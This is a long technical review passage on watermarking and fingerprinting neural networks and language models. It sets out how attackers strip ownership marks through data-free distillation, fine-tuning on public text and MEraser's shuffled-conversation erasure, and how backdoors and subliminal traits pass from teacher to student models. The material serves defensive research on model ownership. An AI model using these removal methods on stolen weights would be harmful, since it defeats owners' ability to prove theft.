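Lu and colleagues tested three ways for an owner to resist their attack on CIFAR-10. One was to train with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much the model can reveal about any example. The two marks they tried survived at every noise level, but the model's accuracy fell from about 94% with ordinary training to 78% to 80% with the least noise and 53% to 57% with the most.

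Decoy triggers reduced ordinary accuracy less, by an average of about three points, Lu and colleagues estimate. The owner of a mark with various labels adds extra triggers that all have the same label, so that the attacker mistakes the mark for a fixed-class one and unlearns the wrong images. With 200 decoys, both marks tested kept a rescaled accuracy above 95%. The attacker could respond by treating every mark as one with various labels. On CIFAR-10, treating two fixed-class marks this way still removed them and lowered accuracy by no more than about three points, but the attacker had real images to protect the model's accuracy.

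The owner can also use more triggers, which makes it harder to tell reconstructed triggers from ordinary reconstructions. With 1,000 triggers instead of 100, the entangled mark kept a rescaled accuracy of 62% after the attack, and with 5,000 it kept 80%. Using 5,000 triggers lowered the accuracy of the owner's model from 94.0% to 89.4%. The same number of triggers for the printed-text mark lowered the model's accuracy by about as much, but the mark kept a rescaled accuracy of only 58%.

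According to Lu and colleagues, an attacker with real images can get around a large trigger set by skipping the separation step and using those images to preserve accuracy. An attacker without images can't do this, so access to even 1,000 suitable photographs could determine whether removing such a watermark succeeds.

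## Distillation on synthetic data

Neural Dehydration reconstructs images from a stolen model so that the attacker can make the model unlearn them. An attacker can also use reconstructed images to train a new network, which contains none of the stolen weights. The stolen model (the teacher) supplies the outputs that the new network (the student) learns to reproduce. Researchers developed this method, called data-free distillation, to shrink large models when privacy rules or licences make the original training data unavailable.

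### Making a training set out of the weights

Most later methods build on DeepInversion, a technique from *Dreaming to Distill* (2019). Like Neural Dehydration, it adjusts random pixels until the teacher gives a chosen answer and the activations match the records in the batch normalisation layers. Without the second condition, many meaningless patterns would pass. In outline, the cost of a batch of images *x* meant for class *c* is

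*L*(*x*) = *L*₀(*x*, *c*) + Σₗ (|μₗ(*x*) − *m*ₗ| + |σ²ₗ(*x*) − *v*ₗ|).

*L*₀ is low when the teacher gives the chosen answer. For layer *l*, *m*ₗ and *v*ₗ are the recorded mean and variance, and μₗ and σ²ₗ are the mean and variance that the synthetic images produce. If a layer recorded a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, a batch with 0.8 and 0.09 adds 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35 to the loss, while a batch with 0.55 and 0.05 adds 0.06.

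Newer methods usually train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, instead of adjusting each image separately. Some also train the generator to produce images on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ, so that it keeps supplying examples on which the student has not yet learned to match the teacher.

*Beyond Statistical Priors* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, UniDFKD, with four earlier ones. The table shows the student's test accuracy when the teacher and student are both standard networks with batch normalisation. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

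| Student's training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training set | 95.2% | 77.1% | 84.7% |
| DeepInversion | 89.7% | 61.3% | 56.0% |
| CMI | 94.8% | 77.0% | 70.4% |
| NAYER | 95.2% | 77.5% | 78.6% |
| UniDFKD | 95.3% | 77.4% | 83.1% |

On both CIFAR tasks, a student trained on synthetic images is now as accurate as one trained on the real photographs. An attacker who has a CIFAR classifier's weights therefore doesn't need its training set to make an accurate copy.

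Larger images were harder for the early methods. *Dreaming to Distill* reported a minimal loss of accuracy on ImageNet, but in tests by He and colleagues, DeepInversion left the student almost 29 points behind on ImageNet-100. UniDFKD reduces that gap to less than two points. Both figures slightly understate the gap an attacker would face, because He and colleagues report each student's best validation accuracy, and an attacker without real images could not tell when the student had reached it.

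Many newer image networks have no batch normalisation layers and so store no such statistics. On ImageNet-100, when the teacher and student were both networks of this kind, none of the earlier methods got a student above 40% accuracy, compared with 83% to 88% for real data. UniDFKD reached 71% for two types of transformer and 83.4% for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network.

UniDFKD replaces the missing statistics with general knowledge about images. A language model writes descriptions of each class, and a text encoder turns them into numbers that guide the generator. The method also assumes that objects usually appear near the centre of a photograph, and it trains the student to find evidence for each class in the same parts of the image as the teacher. It uses no photographs directly, but the text encoder was trained on captioned images, so public data still contributes. In one CIFAR-10 test,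 the student reached 93.9% accuracy with the descriptions and 92.7% without them.

These methods need the teacher's weights to work out how to change each image. *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2026) studies attackers who can only send images and read the answers. Every method it tested did well on simple tasks such as recognising digits. On more complex tasks, students trained on plain noise did little better than guessing, and the gaps between methods widened. So an attacker without the weights again has a greater need for real photographs.

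### When the teacher generates the text

A language model generates realistic training examples in normal use, so nobody has to reconstruct them from its weights. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) prompted a model with nine billion weights to write 200,000 pairs of questions and answers, then trained Llama-7b, an older public model, on them.

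Llama-7b originally scored 2.64 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of writing, reasoning and coding. Training it on the teacher's watermarked text, without the teacher's own training data, raised its score to between 3.86 and 4.24, depending on the watermark. Its accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 41.8% to between 43.6% and 47.8%.

However, the student had already learned English and much else from public text. The 200,000 pairs improved an existing model but would have been far too few to train one from scratch. Withholding the training set therefore deprives an attacker of much less for a language model than for an image classifier, provided that the attacker can start from a good public model.

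### Whether the mark reaches the student

Distillation on real photographs usually does not transfer a black-box watermark to the student, because those photographs don't trigger it. Distillation on synthetic inputs can transfer the watermark if the inputs resemble the triggers, or if the teacher's outputs on other inputs contain traces of the watermarked behaviour.

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, tested this with ten backdoors, which work the same way as trigger-set watermarks. They distilled each CIFAR-10 teacher into a smaller student, using either 10,000 real photographs or one of three methods that need no training data. None of the backdoors reached the student when real photographs were used, but each data-free method passed on between three and eight of them with a success rate above 90%.

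The table gives the share of trigger images that got the backdoor's answer, for seven of the ten triggers and one of the image-generation methods.

| Trigger | Teacher | Student, generated images | Student, 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in the corner | 99.9% | 96.9% | 4.3% |
| Small optimised square | 98.7% | 96.8% | 1.7% |
| Noise-like pattern | 100% | 93.9% | 11.1% |
| Second picture blended in | 99.7% | 74.4% | 4.3% |
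| Plain square in the corner | 97.8% | 37.8% | 9.1% |
| Invisible change across the image | 100% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Faint wave pattern | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Even the plain square's 37.8% would be useful evidence for an owner, since the student trained on photographs gave that answer only 9.1% of the time.

The method in the table rewards the generator for images on which teacher and student disagree, which helps explain the result. A new student has no backdoor, so the two networks disagree most strongly on images that contain the trigger. The generator can therefore end up producing something like the trigger. Triggers spread thinly over the image often failed to transfer to the student, although the noise-like pattern was an exception. Perhaps the generator is less likely to find thinly spread triggers.

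Another method trained the student on patches cut from a single large photograph, with no generator and no triggers. The backdoor triggered by the noise-like pattern still transferred to the student, with a 100% success rate. Hong and colleagues attribute this to traces of the backdoor in the teacher's full probabilities, and note that random alterations of the patches can resemble the pattern. Their result supports the earlier explanation of why watermarks survived Knockoff Nets, which also trained students on unrelated photographs and full probabilities.

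The teacher's size mattered too. When Hong and colleagues used a deeper teacher, the success rate in the student fell from 96.9% to 4.6% for the grid and from 93.9% to 54.5% for the noise-like pattern.

Hong and colleagues then added two safeguards to data-free distillation. The first gives less influence to images that keep their label when the network's channels are shuffled. Such images are suspicious because triggers usually act through a few channels. The second, used late in training, looks for one small change that alters the student's answers to most images, and trains the student to ignore it. They designed these safeguards to protect people who download untrustworthy models, but acknowledge that the same method could remove an ownership mark.

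Their results for the noise-like pattern show what real data contributes.

| Student's training | Test accuracy | Trigger answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real photographs | 77.5% | 11.1% |
| Generated images (CMI) | 89.1% | 99.0% |
| Generated images (CMI) with safeguards | 79.8% | 8.0% |

The student trained on real photographs was less accurate than the one trained on generated images, but it did not inherit the backdoor. With the safeguards, a student trained on no real data was about as accurate and as free of the backdoor as one trained on 10,000 photographs. In this case, extra computation replaced the photographs, although the student still fell 14 points short of its teacher.

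Watermarks may transfer to the student less easily than these backdoors. Hong and colleagues put triggers in 10% of the training images, or about 5,000, while the trigger set of Adi and colleagues has 100. Hong and colleagues also did not test unrelated pictures with random labels, where the student would have to learn each picture's label separately.

### Traits that cross through unrelated text

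In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from text with no apparent connection to that trait. They called this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. A researcher instructs a language model to be obsessed with cats and asks it to continue lists of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on the resulting numbers, sometimes becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

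Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student having the same starting weights. When two networks start from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs tends to make it more like the other in every respect, including traits that aren't mentioned in the outputs. The researchers found no such transfer between models that started from different weights.

Later papers disagree about the cause. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found the effect without LoRA, and between models that differed in their starting weights, training text, size or architecture. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up a related trait in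 addition to, or instead of, the teacher's.

A test of a watermark called PROSE suggests that an attacker may be able to avoid a watermark by choosing harmless prompts. This would not work if a watermark behaved like a general preference, such as a fondness for cats. But a general preference slightly affects many of a model's answers, while a watermark usually has a strong effect on a few inputs. The experiments on subliminal learning did not test watermarks.

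### PROSE: a mark in the shape of conclusions

*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROSE. The owner chooses a subject, such as school mathematics, and trains the model to phrase its conclusions on that subject in one of four secret grammatical structures. A structure specifies how the parts of a sentence relate, but not which words to use. "After adding the prices, the total comes to 12" and "the total comes to 30 once we add the lengths" have the same structure. PROSE does not use secret trigger questions.

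To embed the mark, the owner asks another model to answer mathematics questions in these structures and keeps only the answers that a parser confirms follow them. The owner then fine-tunes their own model on 500 of these answers, mixed with 500 ordinary examples so that the model uses the structures only for mathematics.

To check a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 new mathematics questions and counts the conclusions that have a secret structure. The decision threshold is

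τ = *Mp* + √((*M*/2) ln(1/α)), rounded up.

*M* is the number of questions, *p* is the highest plausible rate of accidental matches, and α is the accepted risk of a false accusation. Three unmarked models produced no matches in 100 questions each, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.95%. For α = 0.001, the threshold is 2.95 + 18.58 = 21.53, or 22 matches. The marked models produced between 96 and 100 matches.

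Sun and colleagues then trained students on a marked model's answers to 1,000 questions and varied how many of the questions were about mathematics.

| Mathematics questions among the 1,000 | Student's matches out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 100 | 78 |
| 200 | 82 |
| 400 | 89 |
| 800 | 93 |

Fifty questions on the watermark's subject were enough to put the student far above the threshold. Without any, the watermark did not transfer, although the teacher and student were probably both versions of Qwen2.5-3B and so shared the starting weights that Cloud and colleagues thought necessary for subliminal learning. An attacker could therefore avoid this watermark by avoiding its subject, but doesn't know what the subject is. An attacker who wants the teacher's skill at mathematics also has to ask it about mathematics, and so can't avoid a watermark on that subject.

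Five competing marks did not transfer to the student in any of these tests. This is unsurprising for four of them, which rely on secret questions or conversations that the attacker never used. The fifth also covers mathematics in general, but it had been hard to embed. Sun and colleagues had to change its training data before it worked in all three of their models.

The threshold is less secure for other subjects. On medical questions, unmarked models matched 6 to 10 times out of 100, so the same formula would give a threshold of about 35. The marked medical models, which matched at least 94 times under normal conditions, would still easily exceed that. Sun and colleagues concede that an attacker who worked out the structures might be able to filter or rewrite them.

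### Functional Subspace Watermarking: a mark in the internal values

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, propose a white-box mark. A language model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers at each layer. The owner looks for directions in the middle layer's list that matter to the model's answers but change little when someone compresses the model. For a direction *u*, the measure is

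λ = *u*ᵀ*Fu* / *u*ᵀ*Cu*.

*F* measures how strongly a change in that direction affects the model's predictions, and *C* measures how much simulated compression disturbs it. A direction with *F* = 3 and *C* = 0.5 scores 6, while one with *F* = 4 and *C* = 2 scores 2. The owner avoids the highest-scoring directions, because changing them damages the model, and fine-tunes the model to encode a message in the directions that score just below them.

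The next table shows how much of the mark remained after what Ding and colleagues call backbone distillation.

| Model | Detection score kept | Message bits correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 84% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 44% | 100% |

The bits alone are weak evidence. The figures rise in steps of an eighth, which suggests an eight-bit message, and random guessing would get at least five bits right more than a third of the time. The detection score is stronger evidence. After distillation, DeepSeek-7B scored 1.66, well above the 0.69 that Ding and colleagues require for a false-accusation risk of one in 100 million.

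They also chose the number of directions for each model by checking which setting kept the most of the score after the attack. For Llama-2-7B, the chosen setting kept 96%, while the other four kept between 37% and 65%. An owner who did not know which attack to expect would probably do worse.

The main limitation is that Ding and colleagues consider only attacks that preserve the model's internal representations. They exclude distillation into a student that can develop its own representations, as happens when an attacker trains a different public model on the teacher's text. Embedding the watermark also made the models worse at predicting text. The effect was slight in four cases but considerable in DeepSeek-7B, whose perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 59.5 to 77.3.

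### Antidistillation Fingerprinting: a mark in the text

Another approach is to watermark the text that the student learns from. In a common kind of text watermark, each time the model chooses a token (a word or part of a word), the service uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and makes green tokens slightly more likely. A student trained on enough of this text also becomes more likely to choose green tokens.

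Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, try to make this preference easier to learn. They use a stand-in for the unknown student, called a proxy, to estimate which token choices would teach it most about the green list. The adjustment to the score of token *t* is proportional to

Δₜ = *q*ₜ(*g*ₜ − *G*).

Here *q*ₜ is the proxy's probability for the token, *g*ₜ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and *G* is the total probability of all green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives "the" 60%, "a" 30% and "its" 10%, and only "a" is red. Then *G* is 0.7, and the adjustments are +0.18 for "the", −0.21 for "a" and +0.03 for "its". The ordinary scheme would raise "the" and "its" equally, even though "its" is an unlikely choice that could spoil the sentence.

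To test a suspect model, the owner measures how often it prefers green tokens in *n* different contexts. If half the vocabulary is green and the observed share is *s*, the probability that an unrelated model would show a share at least this high is at most exp(−2*n*(*s* − 0.5)²). For a share of 52%, this bound is 0.45 with 1,000 contexts, which is too high to prove anything, and 0.0003 with 10,000.

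Xu and colleagues trained student models on a teacher model's solutions to 7,473 school mathematics problems. When both schemes reduced the teacher's accuracy equally, the probability of a chance result was 0.01 with the new scheme and 0.09 with the other. The new scheme also did better on dialogue and programming, and when the student's architecture differed from the proxy's. But 0.01 is still weak support for an accusation of theft. The signal also fades when only part of the student's training text carries the mark, which would happen if the owner marked only the answers given to customers it suspected.

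A text watermark of this kind also does nothing against someone who has stolen the weights. The service adds it while choosing each token, so a thief who runs the model privately can leave it out. PROSE and Functional Subspace Watermarking don't have this weakness, because the model's owner trains the mark into the weights.

### Whether inherited text marks last

Pan and colleagues studied attackers who have only a service's marked text. They tested an ordinary green-list watermark and SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbots. How much of the watermark the student model inherited depended mainly on how many preceding tokens determined which tokens the watermark favored. With one preceding token, both marks were unmistakable in a million tokens of the student's output. With two, the green-list mark was still clear but SynthID-Text was undetectable, and with three, both were undetectable.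 Longer sequences of tokens recur less often, so the student sees too few examples of each to learn which tokens the watermark favors after it.

They then tried to remove the inherited marks in three ways. In the first, another model paraphrased the training text. For the other two, they estimated the watermark's preferences by comparing the student before and after training, then used the estimate either to steer the paraphrasing or to counteract the preferences whenever the finished student chose a token. The table gives the results for the green-list mark with one preceding token.

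| Treatment | Probability of a chance result, 30,000 tokens | MT-Bench score | Preparation on eight processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 | – |
| Paraphrasing | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 | 32 hours |
| Steered paraphrasing | 0.74 | 2.94 | 37 hours |
| Counteracting the preferences | 0.012 | 4.02 | 4 hours |

Pan and colleagues conclude that the last two treatments remove the marks thoroughly. Their figures support this for steered paraphrasing but are less convincing for counteracting the student's preferences. After that treatment, the probability of a chance result fell from 0.099 with 10,000 tokens to 0.034 with 20,000 and 0.012 with 30,000. A weak remaining mark would produce this pattern. If the trend continued, 100,000 tokens would reduce the probability to about one in 40,000, and an owner could collect that much text from a public service.

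The treatment that did hide the watermark removed most of the student's gain over the 2.64 that Llama-7b scores before distillation. With SynthID-Text, steered paraphrasing left one student at 2.01, below its score before distillation.

Using several teachers also weakens the marks, with no extra processing. When half of the text came from a teacher with one green list and half from a teacher with the opposite list, the two preferences cancelled out and neither mark was detectable. Opposite lists are unlikely in practice, but marks with unrelated keys also became harder to detect as the number of teachers grew. The quality of the students stayed about the same.

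### Where computation becomes the main expense

Computation replaces data as the limiting resource when additional real examples would no longer improve the student. Image classifiers on the scale of CIFAR-10 have reached that point, at least for accuracy. The extra computation is modest. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, students needed 200 to 500 passes over synthetic or unrelated images, compared with 170 over real photographs, and the safeguards made one of the methods only about 3% slower. For larger images and newer architectures, the choice of distillation method has mattered more than the amount of data or computation. UniDFKD raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 by 30 to 40 points over earlier methods without using any real photographs.

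With language models, most of the processor time goes into producing text. Pan and colleagues needed about an hour on eight processors to train Llama-7b on the 200,000 pairs, but about 32 hours to paraphrase them. The original pairs probably also took longer to generate than to train on, because a model generates text one token at a time but can process existing text in parallel. An attacker who uses a public service pays the service's prices for this text and may attract attention with so many requests, while an attacker who has the weights pays only for processors.

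The student lost quality because a weaker model had paraphrased the teacher's answers, so more processor time would not have helped. To keep that quality, the attacker would need unmarked text as good as the teacher's own. An attacker who has stolen the weights can generate such text freely, but a customer of the service cannot.

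## Removing marks from language models with public text

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that an employee of a business partner had leaked one of Mistral's internal models. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes the case. Anyone who downloaded the file had Mistral's weights but not its training data. But they could get almost any amount of public text, including web pages, chatbot conversations and instructions with answers. Such text may be enough to remove some watermarks, though perhaps not without damaging the model.

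### Secret answers and biased wording

Owners put two main types of black-box mark into language models. For a secret-answer mark, the owner trains the model to give preassigned answers to a few secret prompts, as with a trigger set. A text-bias mark makes the model slightly favour certain words in most of what it writes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* that one paper calls secret-answer marks "instructional fingerprinting" and another calls them "backdoor watermarking".

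Secret-answer marks differ mainly in their prompts. Instructional fingerprinting uses classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, all leading to the same answer. UTF uses tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. HashChain uses ordinary-looking questions and a cryptographic function that picks a separate answer for each. In all three, the model memorises which answer goes with each prompt. Public text hardly ever contains these prompts, so further training on it rarely teaches the model a different answer.

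A text-bias mark, which makes a model favour words chosen by its owner, is more vulnerable to removal with public text. Human writers don't favour those words, so training the model on almost any human text, whatever its topic, weakens the bias. An attacker shouldn't need the owner's data, although training on public text may also change the model's abilities.

The green-list watermark described earlier favours secret sets of tokens during generation, so a thief can leave it out. Owners can prevent this by building the watermark into the weights. For a distilled text watermark, the owner trains the model to imitate its own watermarked output, which spreads the preference for those tokens across all the weights. GaussMark instead adds secret random noise to selected weights. To check a text, the owner calculates how a small change in each of those weights would affect the text's probability,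 and tests whether the pattern of these effects matches the noise.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change only the last layer of the model. This layer multiplies the model's internal state *h*, a list of numbers, by a matrix *U* to give every token a score. OpenStamp adds a second matrix:

scores = (*U* + Δ*W*)*h*, where Δ*W* = *GSP*.

The matrix *P* rearranges internal states so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. *S* uses the result to select among 254 secret green lists, and *G* raises the scores of the tokens on the selected list. The selection is approximate, so several lists can apply at once. The owner checks a text by averaging log(*p*₁/*p*₀) over its tokens, where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are a token's probabilities under the marked and original models. A token with *p*₁ = 0.12 and *p*₀ = 0.10 adds 0.18 to the total, while one with *p*₁ = 0.27 and *p*₀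 = 0.30 subtracts 0.11. Text from the marked model tends to have a higher average.

WoE, the method of te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, is for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The owner secretly picks three experts in the later layers and trains them to favour a green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary. The bias acts only when the router selects one of the three. To check a text, the owner runs it through the marked model to find those positions and computes

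*Z* = (*H* − Σμₜ) / √(Σμₜ(1 − μₜ)).

*H* is the number of green tokens that followed, and μₜ is the probability that the unmarked model would have produced a green token at position *t*. A 300-token text has a little over 100 such positions. If there are exactly 100 and μₜ is 25% at each, the owner expects 25 green tokens. If there are 48, *Z* is (48 − 25)/4.33 = 5.3, which is about the average for one of the marked models.

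### Fine-tuning on web pages

Te Lintelo and colleagues tested an attack in which the thief fine-tunes the stolen model for 1,000 steps on OpenWebText, a free collection of web pages. They attacked two small models, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and compared their own mark with a distilled text watermark and a version of GaussMark adapted to mixture-of-experts models. The table shows the share of 300-token texts that the owner could identify, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts.

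| Mark | OLMoE, before → after | DeepSeek, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| WoE | 95.3% → 60.4% | 91.6% → 65.5% |
| GaussMark variant | 88.1% → 38.5% | 86.3% → 37.2% |
| Distilled text watermark | 90.1% → 17.2% | 85.8% → 18.6% |

The attacker needed very little text by web standards. If the training batches were as large as those used to embed WoE, 1,000 steps covered about four million tokens. WoE lost most of its strength in the first 500 steps and little after that, so more of the same training might not have removed the rest.

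All three marks could still be used to recognise a copied model, however. These figures are for single texts, and an owner can collect hundreds from a suspect service. Even with the weakest mark, about 17 texts in 100 would be flagged, compared with about one in 100 from an unmarked model. If false alarms were independent, an unmarked model would produce that many less than once in a trillion times. Texts from one model aren't fully independent, and unusual settings can raise the number of false alarms. When an unmarked model always chose its most likely token, WoE's test flagged up to 5.5% of its texts, which is still well below 17%.

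Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) also pool the evidence from many answers in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*. They count the green tokens in all the answers together:

*z* = (*N* − γ*L*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*L*).

*N* is the number of green tokens, *L* is the total number of tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. Detection requires a *z* above 4, which an unmarked model exceeds about three times in 100,000. With γ at 25%, a single answer of 256 tokens must be about 36% green to exceed this threshold. For 200,000 tokens, 25.4% is enough. A thief who runs a public service therefore has to remove a text-bias mark almost completely through fine-tuning to avoid detection.

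Bakshi and colleagues ran a longer attack on OpenStamp, using about 60 million tokens of OpenWebText. They compared OpenStamp with GaussMark, a distilled text watermark and a mark called Unremovable, which always favours the same tokens. All four marks faded on both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and OpenStamp remained the easiest to detect. But they used a tenth of the learning rate that te Lintelo and colleagues used. Image watermarks often looked durable until someone raised the learning rate, so this result may not hold at a higher rate. Bakshi and colleagues had used OpenWebText to build OpenStamp's matrices *P* and *S*, so their test doesn't show how well the mark survives an attack with a different kind of text.

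Marks can also fade when nobody is trying to remove them. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned the marked models on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers, as a customer might do to build an assistant. They looked for the marks in 200-token continuations of news stories and in answers to new instructions. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, again at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Mark | News text identified | Answers identified |
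|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100% | 69.9% |
| Unremovable | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| Distilled text watermark | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| GaussMark | 77.5% | 30.1% |

For Mistral-7B, OpenStamp's figures were 99.8% and 45.4%. The table compares two kinds of text after tuning, so part of the gap may exist because answers to instructions are more predictable and leave less room for a bias. Still, someone who sells access to a stolen chatbot publishes answers, not news stories. The tuning didn't change the layer that holds OpenStamp's mark, so if it weakened the mark, it did so by changing the internal states that reach that layer.

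Neither study gives the accuracy of the models after fine-tuning on OpenWebText, so it is unknown how much accuracy an attacker would lose by removing the marks. Bakshi and colleagues tested OpenStamp before any attack and found no meaningful loss on science questions, yes-or-no questions and everyday reasoning. The losses that te Lintelo and colleagues report were also measured before any attack. WoE lowered average accuracy by 0.2 points on OLMoE and 0.5 on DeepSeek, GaussMark by about 3, and the distilled watermark by about 5 or 6.

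Te Lintelo and colleagues measured how much an attack that uses no text damages the model. An attacker who knows how WoE chooses its experts can switch off every candidate, about a fifth of the experts in the later layers. This removed the mark but lowered accuracy by 5.3 points on OLMoE and 6.0 on DeepSeek, just over the five-point limit of Lukas and colleagues. It also more than doubled the perplexity of the models' text. Switching off three quarters of the candidates lowered accuracy by less than four points, but 35% to 43% of texts were still identifiable.

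Both OpenStamp and WoE depend on the owner keeping the original, unmarked weights private. An attacker who had them could subtract them from the marked weights and see exactly where the mark was.

### Erasing secret answers with 900 conversations

Public text has worked better against secret answers, though not through ordinary fine-tuning. In *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning a marked Llama-2-7B on 6,000 ordinary chatbot conversations left all of the secret answers planted by instructional fingerprinting, 3% of those planted by UTF and none of those planted by HashChain. Fine-tuning on only 300 ordinary conversations left 75% of the UTF answers.

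MEraser first trains the model on 300 conversations in which the replies have been shuffled, so that a question about cooking might get an answer about history. This weakens the links the model has learned between particular prompts and answers, including the secret pairs that mark it. It also harms normal conversation, so a second round of training on 600 correctly matched conversations repairs the damage. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret prompts.

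MEraser removed every secret answer from Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and AmberChat-7B, for all three types of mark. The next table gives each model's perplexity (lower is better) when marked, after the shuffled conversations, and after the repair.

| Mark | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | AmberChat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional fingerprinting | 4.80 → 17.33 → 7.31 | 4.09 → 15.85 → 6.87 | 4.26 → 25.2 → 9.10 |
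| UTF | 9.31 → 5.35 → 4.48 | 5.01 → 8.01 → 4.12 | 7.62 → 8.08 → 5.01 |
| HashChain | 6.71 → 5.53 → 4.65 | 5.11 → 5.87 → 4.00 | 9.10 → 6.07 → 4.91 |

With instructional fingerprinting, perplexity ended between 52% and 114% higher than it began, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' statement that it returned close to its starting value. For the other two marks it ended lower than it began, probably because embedding the mark had damaged the model and the new training undid some of that damage.

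They also adjusted the attack's strength to each mark. A thief who doesn't know which mark is present would have to assume it is the one hardest to remove and accept a loss like that in the first row.

All 900 conversations came from Guanaco, a public collection of chatbot dialogues in several languages. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss whether these conversations resembled the models' training data. The conversations clearly didn't resemble the secret prompts, which were made of text such as rare tokens and Pokémon names. They were probably more like the data used to train AmberChat as a chatbot, but they were nothing like the huge general collections used to train Llama 2 and Mistral. So the attacker could remove the marks without the owner's corpus or a close copy of it.

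It is less clear whether removing the mark preserved the model's performance. On Mistral-7B with the UTF mark, scores on five tests of reading and reasoning fell by 1.7 to 7.8 points. The largest drop was from 48.1% to 40.3% on a test with three possible answers, where guessing gives 33%, so the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing. This result also missed the researchers' target of keeping more than 90% of the original accuracy. With HashChain, four scores fell by 0.6 to 4.7 points and one rose.

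An attacker may not need conversations if the owner built the stolen model from a public one. Zhang and colleagues averaged the weights of a marked Llama with those of WizardMath, a public mathematics model from the same family. This removed instructional fingerprinting and UTF completely, but more than half of HashChain's answers remained. They also trained an erasing add-on using the public model alone and attached it to marked versions. This removed most marks, though in one case 37.5% of UTF's answers remained. Neither method can be used against a model that its owner trained from scratch and never released without a mark.

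### A mark that shares the model's skills

Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SAME*, try to make this kind of erasure self-defeating. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before processing it. SAME gives every token a second, secret embedding and trains the model to understand both versions:

*L* = *L*(*f*(*N*(*x*)), *y*) + *L*(*f*(*P*(*x*)), *y*).

Here *f* is the model, *N*(*x*) is the prompt in ordinary embeddings, *P*(*x*) is the same prompt in secret embeddings and *y* is the correct answer. The model learns to read the secret embeddings as a private code. The owner can use the code to ask for one of 20 preassigned answers, or to ask any new question and see whether the reply makes sense. Reading the code relies on the same abilities as ordinary conversation, so damaging the model's ability to read it should damage those abilities too.

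A model marked with SAME still gave all its preassigned answers after fine-tuning on each of nine public datasets. The check with new questions was less convincing on some tasks. In the private code, the model scored 28% on a four-option general-knowledge test, where guessing gives 25%, and 56% on yes-or-no questions. In ordinary language, it scored 73% and 89%.

Song and colleagues then tried MEraser with 500 shuffled examples and 1,000 correct ones. The quality of replies to ordinary and coded prompts fell and recovered together. This supports their theory, but both sets of examples came from Alpaca, the dataset they had also used to embed the mark, so their attacker had the owner's data rather than only unrelated public text. Retraining on Alpaca may have restored the replies to coded prompts as well, and a different dataset might have restored only the ordinary ones.

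Another of their tests suggests that training can damage the private code before it damages the ordinary skill. They trained the marked model on heavily distorted ordinary embeddings and then asked it how iPhones differ from Android phones. Its reply in ordinary language was repetitive but on topic. In the private code, it replied that the sum of two numbers was 10. This is only one example, so it can't settle the matter.

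SAME also requires the owner to feed embeddings directly into the suspect model, which a normal public service doesn't allow.

### What the accuracy tests leave out

Most of these studies judge a model by general tests, often multiple-choice ones. Hwang and colleagues show how much such tests can miss. They re-examined a method that trains a text-bias mark into a model but confines it to a secret subject or language, in this case French. This mark combines features of the two types, because the owner has to write to the model in French to see the bias. The method's designers had reported little loss of quality.

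| Llama-3.1-8B in French | Unmarked | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a French benchmark | 64% | 61% |
| Perplexity of stories | 4.63 | 28.27 |
| Story quality, out of 10 | 7.76 | 3.73 |

The benchmark score fell by three points, while the quality of the stories, as judged by GPT-5, fell by half. The benchmark only requires a model to rank the right option above a few others, whereas writing a story takes hundreds of good choices in a row, and a bias can spoil any of them. The designers had also mislabelled the average uncertainty of the model's predictions as perplexity, and this uncertainty rose much less than perplexity did.

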